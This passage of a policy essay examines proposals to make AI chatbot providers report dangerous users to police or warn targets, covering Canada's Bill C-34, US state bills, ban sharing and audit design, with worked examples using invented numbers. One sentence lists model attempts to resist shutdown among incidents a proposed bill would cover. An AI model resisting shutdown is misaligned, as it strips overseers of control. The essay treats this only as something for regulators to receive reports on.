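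Google has already done something similar with location data. The police sent it 982 warrants to identify phones near crime scenes in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. According to Pfefferkorn, they eventually made up more than a quarter of the American warrants Google received. In July 2025 Google moved the data onto users' devices, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google may have had several reasons for the change, but Pfefferkorn recommends the change as a lesson for AI companies' lawyers.

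The child-abuse law doesn't require companies to look for abuse material, so their choices can differ widely. In 2023 Meta's services sent NCMEC more than 30 million reports, while Apple sent 267. In 2021 Apple announced software to detect known abuse images, but it abandoned the software the next year after privacy advocates objected. Victims have sued Apple for letting abusers store images on its iCloud service, so far without success. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed one such case in 2026 while saying that the victims "deserve better".

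Encryption doesn't prevent every report. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but it still accounted for about 1.4 million of Meta's reports in 2023, because the company can see things such as profile pictures and messages that users report. A chatbot conversation has no second person who might report it, so an encrypted chatbot would produce far fewer reports.

### Keeping providers looking

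Lawmakers could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In American law, a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. That test would cover a provider that switched off its alerts after employees had warned of dangerous users, but probably not one that had encrypted everything from the start to protect its customers' privacy, because that company would not have been avoiding any particular fact. A broader test, such as the "reason to suspect" standard for banks, would cover more companies but also push them to search, and users could then argue that the government was behind the searches.

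Another possibility is to reward companies that look. American internet law faced this problem in the 1990s, when courts treated the online service CompuServe, which didn't review its users' posts, as a distributor, but treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects services that moderate. A reporting law could likewise protect providers from liability for reasonable mistakes made in reviewing conversations, which would remove most of the $90 million in the example. The reward would have to be modest, because if companies got protection only by scanning conversations and sharing the results with the police, the arrangement would resemble the optional railway tests in *Skinner*.

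Providers also have their own reasons to look. They want to catch people who use stolen access keys, protect their staff from threats, and avoid headlines like the ones after Tumbler Ridge. A company that stopped looking would still face lawsuits over what its chatbot said, because those don't depend on whether an employee had read the conversation. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep past conversations, since chatbots are more useful when they remember them. These reasons are probably enough to keep the largest consumer services monitoring. They are weaker for a small company that sells privacy as its main feature, and such a company would attract users with something to hide.

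A company that searches for its own purposes is not acting as the government's agent, which helps the government in court. A reporting duty that relies on voluntary monitoring is therefore the safest constitutionally, but it is also the easiest to avoid, because a company can choose not to monitor.

### Users who hold back

EFF argues that without privacy protection, people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for chatbots. The best evidence comes from how people behaved after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views had been rising, then dropped suddenly and kept falling. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people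 also made fewer Google searches for terms that might get them into trouble with the government.

Some of the fall in Wikipedia views may have had another cause, since the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had probably raised interest in terrorism temporarily. But the two studies used different data and reached similar conclusions. The people who stopped reading had done nothing illegal, and the government had not announced that it would report anyone. A law requiring chatbot companies to report users might have a larger effect, at least on people who know about it.

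The users silenced by a reporting duty would include some whom a provider would most like to hear from. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might ask a chatbot whether the thoughts are normal, and a good reply could send them to a doctor. Someone afraid of a violent partner might ask about weapons or poisons and look dangerous to the software. Neither can know in advance how a reviewer would read the conversation.

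### People wrongly reported

Nobody appears to count the people whom AI companies have wrongly reported or track what happens to them, so the evidence comes from individual cases in which police acted on false or mistaken reports. The worst outcome is death. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. He gave an address that he thought belonged to a stranger involved in an online quarrel. Officers surrounded the house and killed Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the quarrel, when he came to the door. A hoaxer could do the same through a chatbot if the provider reported the threats as an emergency.

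Mistakes with less violent consequences can still do serious harm. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the images as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, years of family photographs and his phone number. The police obtained a warrant for everything in his Google account, including messages and location history. An investigator couldn't reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked, but concluded from the evidence that no crime had occurred. The father sent Google the police report, and Google still refused to restore his account.

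## Ways to design a duty for AI providers

Anyone drafting a duty for AI providers has to make at least eight choices:

- which harms count
- how much evidence triggers the duty
- who receives the information
- how quickly the provider must act
- what data it hands over
- whether users can sue it over a report
- what it pays for getting a case wrong
- whether anyone tells it later which reports were useful

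Some of these choices limit others. A deadline of a few hours leaves little time for human review, so a law that combined a short deadline with a low reporting threshold would in practice leave the decision to software. Handing over whole conversations helps the recipient judge what the user meant, but it makes the duty harder to defend in court.

The best-known proposals leave many of these choices open.

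| Choice | Marple's bank-style reports | Van Dort's tipline | Lior's narrow duty | Canada's Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Possible crimes, as for banks | Serious, imminent harm | The most serious and credible threats | Death or serious bodily harm |
| Trigger | Not stated | A software flag | A software flag, then human review | The company's own criteria, if it has any |
| Recipient | Not stated, but the police should judge the threat | A tipline, whose experts may tell the police | The authorities and the victim | A regulator, which receives the criteria and not the cases |
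| Speed | Not stated | As soon as reasonably possible, if it copies the child-abuse law | Not stated | None, because the company files a periodic plan |
| Data | Not stated | The whole communication and the user's details, on the same model | Not stated | No personal information |
| Immunity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Penalty | Not stated | Fines that rise with each violation | Damages, if a court finds negligence | Up to 3 per cent of global revenue, for breaking the disclosure rules |
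| Feedback | None | None | None | None |

### Who decides whether a threat is credible

Marple told the New York Times that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are worth investigating. His bank-style reports would leave that decision to the police, because companies would only need a suspicion to file one. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, disagreed. According to The Star, he warned that if companies were forced to do law enforcement's bidding, they might become government agents, and their current investigations would then be unconstitutional searches. That risk is greatest if the law also requires companies to look for suspects.

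Van Dort would give the decision to experts at an independent organisation. She argues that companies would adjust easily because many already have a similar duty in Europe, but German police receive few notices, which suggests that the European duty has required little of companies. Her proposal is also unclear about what would trigger a report. She writes of reporting whatever a company's algorithms flag, but also of "credible threats of serious imminent harm", and a flag doesn't establish that a threat is credible or imminent. She concedes that her law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat wasn't clearly imminent.

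Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, proposes that both the company and outside experts review each case. Bélisle-Pipon's *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* (2026) calls for a legal threshold written with help from mental-health professionals, police and privacy experts. Companies would refer severe cases to an independent commission with trained threat assessors. This would avoid sending armed police straight to someone's door.

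Others want a legal threshold but don't say what it should be. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante points out that banks and health professionals can't set their own reporting standards and argues that AI companies shouldn't either. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds". Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Logic that the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly.

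### Diab's case against any compulsory duty

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes a compulsory duty even with a triage body. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he accepts that Canadian law already makes doctors report suspected child abuse, banks report suspicious transactions and internet companies report child pornography. But he thinks AI companies are much worse placed than any of these, because they would have to predict violence from fragments of conversation, and even clinicians who know a patient's history and access to weapons struggle to predict it.

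Diab also objects that a triage body would still rely on companies scanning millions of private conversations. That is a good argument against making every provider scan, but it is weaker for the largest companies, which already scan for their own reasons.

His point about missing context can also support a duty. Before the shooting, the police had gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times on mental-health calls and had seized firearms there, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. OpenAI knew none of this, and the police didn't know what she had told ChatGPT. A report would have combined the two if whoever received it could look up police records. A triage body without that access would have no more context than the company.

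Diab prefers that governments negotiate voluntary standards with each large provider. He cites the assurances that Sam Altman gave Canada's AI minister in early March, which included reviewing past cases again under OpenAI's new criteria. O'Leary's letter had not promised that review. But Giansante wrote in late May that OpenAI had yet to provide a plan for meeting its commitments. A voluntary agreement also gives the government little to enforce.

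### What Bill C-34 would make companies publish

Canada's government has chosen to make companies disclose their reporting practices rather than require them to report. Under the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Bill C-34 as introduced on 10 June, each company would submit a safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission. The plan would give the company's criteria, "if any", for telling the police when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also state how many times the company had told the police, which forces it had told and in what circumstances.

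The company would have to publish the plan, but without the circumstances of each notification or anything that could prejudice an investigation. Canadians would still normally learn how many users a company had reported, a figure that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now publishes for threats of violence. Owen and Hayes had asked for something similar. They opposed a law centred on reporting because reports would come only when harm was already near, and they wanted a regulator that knew the companies' thresholds in advance.

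The plan has a large gap, however, because the bill doesn't appear to require companies to disclose how many users they considered reporting but didn't. If the bill had been law in 2025, Van Rootselaar would have been missing from OpenAI's figures.

It would also be hard to punish a company for having a bad policy. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking the act, and up to C$20 million or 5 per cent for false or misleading statements. A company that published criteria and then ignored them might face the larger fine, while one that truthfully said it had no criteria would not. A small amendment could require every company to have criteria, but the companies would still choose them.

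The published plans might matter more in court. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* warns that they could become a guide for class actions if a company's measures prove inadequate. A judge in a case like the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could compare what the company did with its plan. The bill would also let employees write to the commission and ask it to keep their names confidential. This could help staff who think their employer is ignoring its own criteria.

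The bill covers only chatbots that the public can reach through a website or app and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. A coding tool that a company sells to other businesses would probably fall outside it. Regulations would set how many users a service needs before the duties apply. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, estimates in *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026) that the bill leaves about 50 key decisions to the cabinet and a regulator that doesn't exist yet.

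Bill C-34 was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons began its second-reading debate on 21 October, and its heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The minister, Marc Miller, says he is open to amendments, and his party has the votes to decide which pass. Most of the debate has been about a social media ban for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, so the clause on police criteria may well pass unchanged.

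British Columbia's attorney general has asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

### State bills and the prosecutors' letters

American state legislators have introduced many chatbot bills, but most concern what the chatbot says to its user. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* counts 464 bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and the use of AI in health care. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the provisions of this year's bills under headings such as disclosure, age checks, content safety and liability, and has no heading for reporting to the police.

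California's AB 1988 covers users who threaten to harm themselves or others. Under the 14 April version, described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), a companion chatbot would have to pause the conversation after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours and direct the user to a crisis line. The pause would give an angry user time to calm down, and no conversation would go to the police. But two threats made four days apart would not trigger the pause.

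An Ohio bill would fine companies up to $50,000 per violation if their chatbots promote self-harm, according to Government Technology's *Ohio Lawmakers Seek Penalties When Chatbots Promote Self-Harm* (2025). A company could comply by changing its chatbot's answers.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants companies to tell the police. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that in the hours and minutes before the Florida State University shooting, the man accused of it asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how the state punishes school shooters. Uthmeier said the questions should have prompted an alert so that officers could assess the threat themselves. A law that gave reviewers a day to decide would not have helped in that case, so his example supports having software alert the police with little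 or no human review. When he announced the plan on 8 September, his office had not drafted a bill.

The 21 prosecutors who wrote to AI companies on 3 December belong to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence. Besides the referrals described earlier, they want human reviewers to read high-risk conversations about firearms, ABC News reports. They also want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" that a user can't undo by claiming to be role-playing. Letting companies refer users to a mental-health crisis team instead of the police is a useful addition, since many angry users need help more than a police visit. The prosecutors also ask companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them, but all of these are requests, and they concern only guns.

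### Sharing banned accounts between providers

None of these proposals would stop a banned user from opening an account with another provider. Providers could make that harder by telling one another whom they have banned and why, as American banks are allowed to do when they suspect fraud. Several technology companies already use a programme called Lantern, which began in 2023, to share signals about accounts that break their child-safety rules. The Stored Communications Act would probably allow AI providers to share names and account details, but not conversations.

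Sharing bans between providers would make mistakes more harmful. In the earlier invented example of security work, 74 per cent of flags were correct when the user named a live target and showed no sign of permission. If a provider banned 1,000 such accounts and every rival copied the bans, 260 honest people would lose access to all the main services. The San Francisco father whom Google wrongly reported could still open an email account elsewhere.

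Many American banks check new customers against ChexSystems, a company that collects records of misused accounts, and customers have a legal right to see their record and dispute mistakes. AI providers that share bans could give users the same right, delete entries after a few years, and treat another company's ban as a reason to review an account rather than close it. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers may still face antitrust challenges, so lawmakers might need to authorise the arrangement.

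Sharing information about a user with other providers might help one of them catch the user trying again, but it wouldn't warn the person or company in danger.

### Laws about incidents involving the model

Several laws already make AI companies report serious incidents, but these laws are mostly about dangerous models and seldom about dangerous users.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.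 One person's plan to attack a school would normally fall well below that threshold.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that has already led to harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The rule would therefore usually not cover a target who is in danger but has not yet been harmed.

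The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act works in a similar way. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* lists the incidents to be reported as theft of a model, attempts by a model to resist shutdown, and capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department could share reports with law enforcement where appropriate, and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. None of these measures requires anyone to warn a user's target.

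A duty to report users could borrow one feature of Moran's bill, which would let companies file an early, incomplete report and add to it later. A provider would then not have to finish its investigation before telling anyone.

### A named company under attack

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model on Tuesday evening to help find weaknesses in the live systems of a named haulage company. The provider's software flags the session at 10 p.m. A reviewer reads it at 9 a.m. the next morning, sees no sign that the company gave permission, and closes the account. The user has already found a way in and will steal the company's customer records at 8 p.m. that day, so the provider has eleven hours after the review to act before the theft.

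Bill C-34, AB 1988 and the prosecutors' requests would not require the provider to tell anyone about the data theft, because nobody's life is in danger. Van Dort's law probably wouldn't either, since it is about threats to people's safety. Lior's narrow duty builds on *Tarasoff*, which concerned violence, so a court would have to extend it to cover data theft.

Marple's reports could cover the case if lawmakers copied the banks' rules closely. The banks' 30-day deadline would be far too slow, but their rule for urgent crimes would require the provider to phone the police on Wednesday morning. The haulage company would hear about the intrusion only if an officer rang it that day.

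A notification duty would work better here. The table shows how the time limit for calling the company would affect the result.

| Time limit for the call | Latest time for the call | Before the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after human review | 9 a.m. on Thursday | No |
| 24 hours after the flag | 10 p.m. on Wednesday | No |
| 4 hours after human review | 1 p.m. on Wednesday | Yes |
| 12 hours after the flag | 10 a.m. on Wednesday | Yes |

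A time limit that starts at the flag also prevents delay before the review, but it would require providers to have reviewers working nights and weekends. That is reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though perhaps not for a small one. A limit that starts at the review costs less, but a provider could leave flags unread for days without breaking it.

### A user who is angry at an unnamed school

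Suppose a user writes several times over three weeks that he hates his old school and that everybody there will be sorry one day. He doesn't name the school or mention a date or a weapon. The provider has his email address and knows roughly where he lives. He could be planning an attack, but he is far more likely to be unhappy and have nobody else to tell.

If lawmakers applied the banks' loose "reason to suspect" standard to this case and added a large fine for failing to report, the reports would overwhelm Marple's system. A provider that feared the fine would report this user and everyone who resembled him.

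Van Dort's law would shift the burden of reviewing reports to the tipline without reducing it. If the software flagged the messages as a serious threat, the provider would have to send them to the tipline, where staff would have to read them. The staff would probably decide not to call the police, so many such reports would go no further.

The duty Lior proposes would probably leave the decision with the provider's reviewers. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior accepts that courts will need standards for when a threat is specific enough and whom a provider should tell. The reviewers can't warn a school they can't identify, but they could keep the account open and watch it to see whether the user later names the school.

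Under Bill C-34, if the user had expressed an "intention" to cause death or serious injury, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct him to a crisis service staffed by humans. If he had only said that people would be sorry, it might not have to. The company would then apply its own criteria for calling the police, if it had any.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the first filter matters so much. Suppose 100,000 users a year write angrily about a school without naming it, and ten of them are planning violence.

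| Who remains after each step | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wrote angrily | 10 | About 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Those who also mention a date, a weapon or a particular victim | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| Those who also have a worrying police record | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |

With no filter, the police would receive about 270 reports a day, nearly all of them worthless. The second step assumes that six of the ten planners and 2 per cent of the others reveal one more detail. Even then, only about one report in 330 would be correct, too few to justify even a quiet police check at the break-even rates calculated earlier.

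The last step assumes that four of the six remaining planners and 5 per cent of the others have relevant records, such as a seized gun or an earlier threat. It raises the share of planners more than tenfold, because the records contain information that the conversation doesn't. This is the best reply to Diab, and it is a reason to prefer a triage body with access to police records over one that only rereads the chats. The drawback is that somebody in government looks up about 2,000 people who have done nothing wrong. The system also misses six of the ten planners and can't check users who can't be identified.

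### How the designs compare

| Design | The haulage company | The angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Marple's bank-style reports | Reports to the state, perhaps too late | Floods the recipient if fines are large |
| Van Dort's tipline | Probably stays silent | Floods the tipline but mostly spares the police |
| Bélisle-Pipon's triage body | Probably stays silent | Depends on the legal threshold |
| Lior's narrow duty | Stays silent unless courts extend it to theft | Probably stays silent |
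| Diab's voluntary standards | Depends on the agreement | Probably stays silent |
| Bill C-34 | Stays silent | May interrupt the chat; reports only if the company chooses |
| AB 1988 | Stays silent | May pause the chat; no report |
| Prosecutors' requests | Stays silent | Stays silent unless the user mentions guns |
| Sharing banned accounts | May stop the user elsewhere; no warning | Only if the provider bans him |
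| Incident-reporting laws | Stay silent unless the damage is enormous | Stay silent |
| Notification duty with a short deadline | Warns the company in time | Stays silent, because there is no one to warn |

None of the published proposals clearly requires the provider to phone the haulage company. This is odd, because the evidence is strongest in that case and a mistaken warning does the least harm. The gap probably exists because shootings have driven the debate.

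### Making careless reports costly too

None of these proposals would penalise a provider for reporting somebody carelessly. The obvious way to offset fines for missed attackers is to fine wrong reports as well, but the amount is hard to set.

Take the earlier example of a $5 million fine for a missed attacker and a report that costs $500, and add a fine, *B*, for each report about a harmless person. If *p* is the chance that the user is an attacker, the provider breaks even when:

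*p* × $5,000,000 = $500 + (1 − *p*) × *B*

*B* has to be about $122,000 to make the provider wait until *p* reaches 2.4 per cent, the break-even point calculated earlier for threats to life. In the example of strict human review, a provider sent 720 correct reports and 10,000 wrong ones. It would owe about $1.2 billion for the wrong ones, even though the reports as a whole were worth having on those figures. Many companies would stop looking for dangerous users rather than risk owing that much.

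Lawmakers could get the same threshold by cutting the fine for failing to report an attacker to about $21,000 and not penalizing wrong reports, but few would vote for so small a fine after a school shooting.

A better approach is to penalise careless decisions but not honest mistakes. A report can be reasonable even if the user turns out to be harmless. The test, both for reports and for decisions not to report, would be whether a competent reviewer, knowing only what the provider knew at the time, would have made the same decision.

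An auditor can check by sampling whether a provider's reports meet the standard. If the provider sends 10,720 reports a year, the auditor could draw 400 at random. If 320 of those meet the standard, the share of all reports that do is very likely between 76 and 84 per cent. Reading the 400 reports would take 200 hours, at half an hour each.

Sampling dismissed cases is harder because the mistakes are so rare. The reviewers in the example dismissed about 990,000 flags, only 180 of which concerned real planners. A random sample of 400 would have a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should instead sample the cases that a first reviewer thought serious and a senior colleague then dismissed. If there were 20,000 of those, including 150 of the 180, a sample of 400 would contain about three of the 150. That group would include cases like Van Rootselaar's account, which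 OpenAI considered referring but didn't.

The auditor could also send the provider invented conversations that fall clearly above or below the reporting threshold. If 200 of them should lead to a report and 160 do, the provider catches about 80 per cent of clear cases, plus or minus six percentage points. The auditor can therefore measure missed cases directly, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

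The people judging the samples shouldn't know what happened afterwards, because hindsight could bias them as it could a jury. An audit can hide the outcomes by mixing cases that ended in violence with hundreds of ordinary ones and removing the names.

Bill C-34's provisions for outside researchers wouldn't allow this kind of audit. They give accredited researchers access to data listed in an inventory that the company files, and the inventory leaves out conversations between users and chatbots. Researchers could count a company's referrals but couldn't judge whether it had referred the right people. The commission might get the conversations through its inspection powers, but a state body that reads private chats raises the same search-law questions as a tipline. An independent auditor, paid by the provider and approved by the regulator, would reduce that problem but may be tempted to go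 easy on the provider to keep its fees.

The penalty could then depend on the provider's overall record. A provider might pay a fine if more than a fifth of its sampled reports, or more than a fifth of its sampled dismissals, fell below the standard. The fines for the two need to be similar, or the provider will again lean towards whichever mistake is cheaper. A provider that stayed within both limits could be immune from lawsuits over individual misjudgements, including lawsuits by people it had wrongly reported. Those people would need some other remedy, such as a right to get their accounts back once the police had cleared them.
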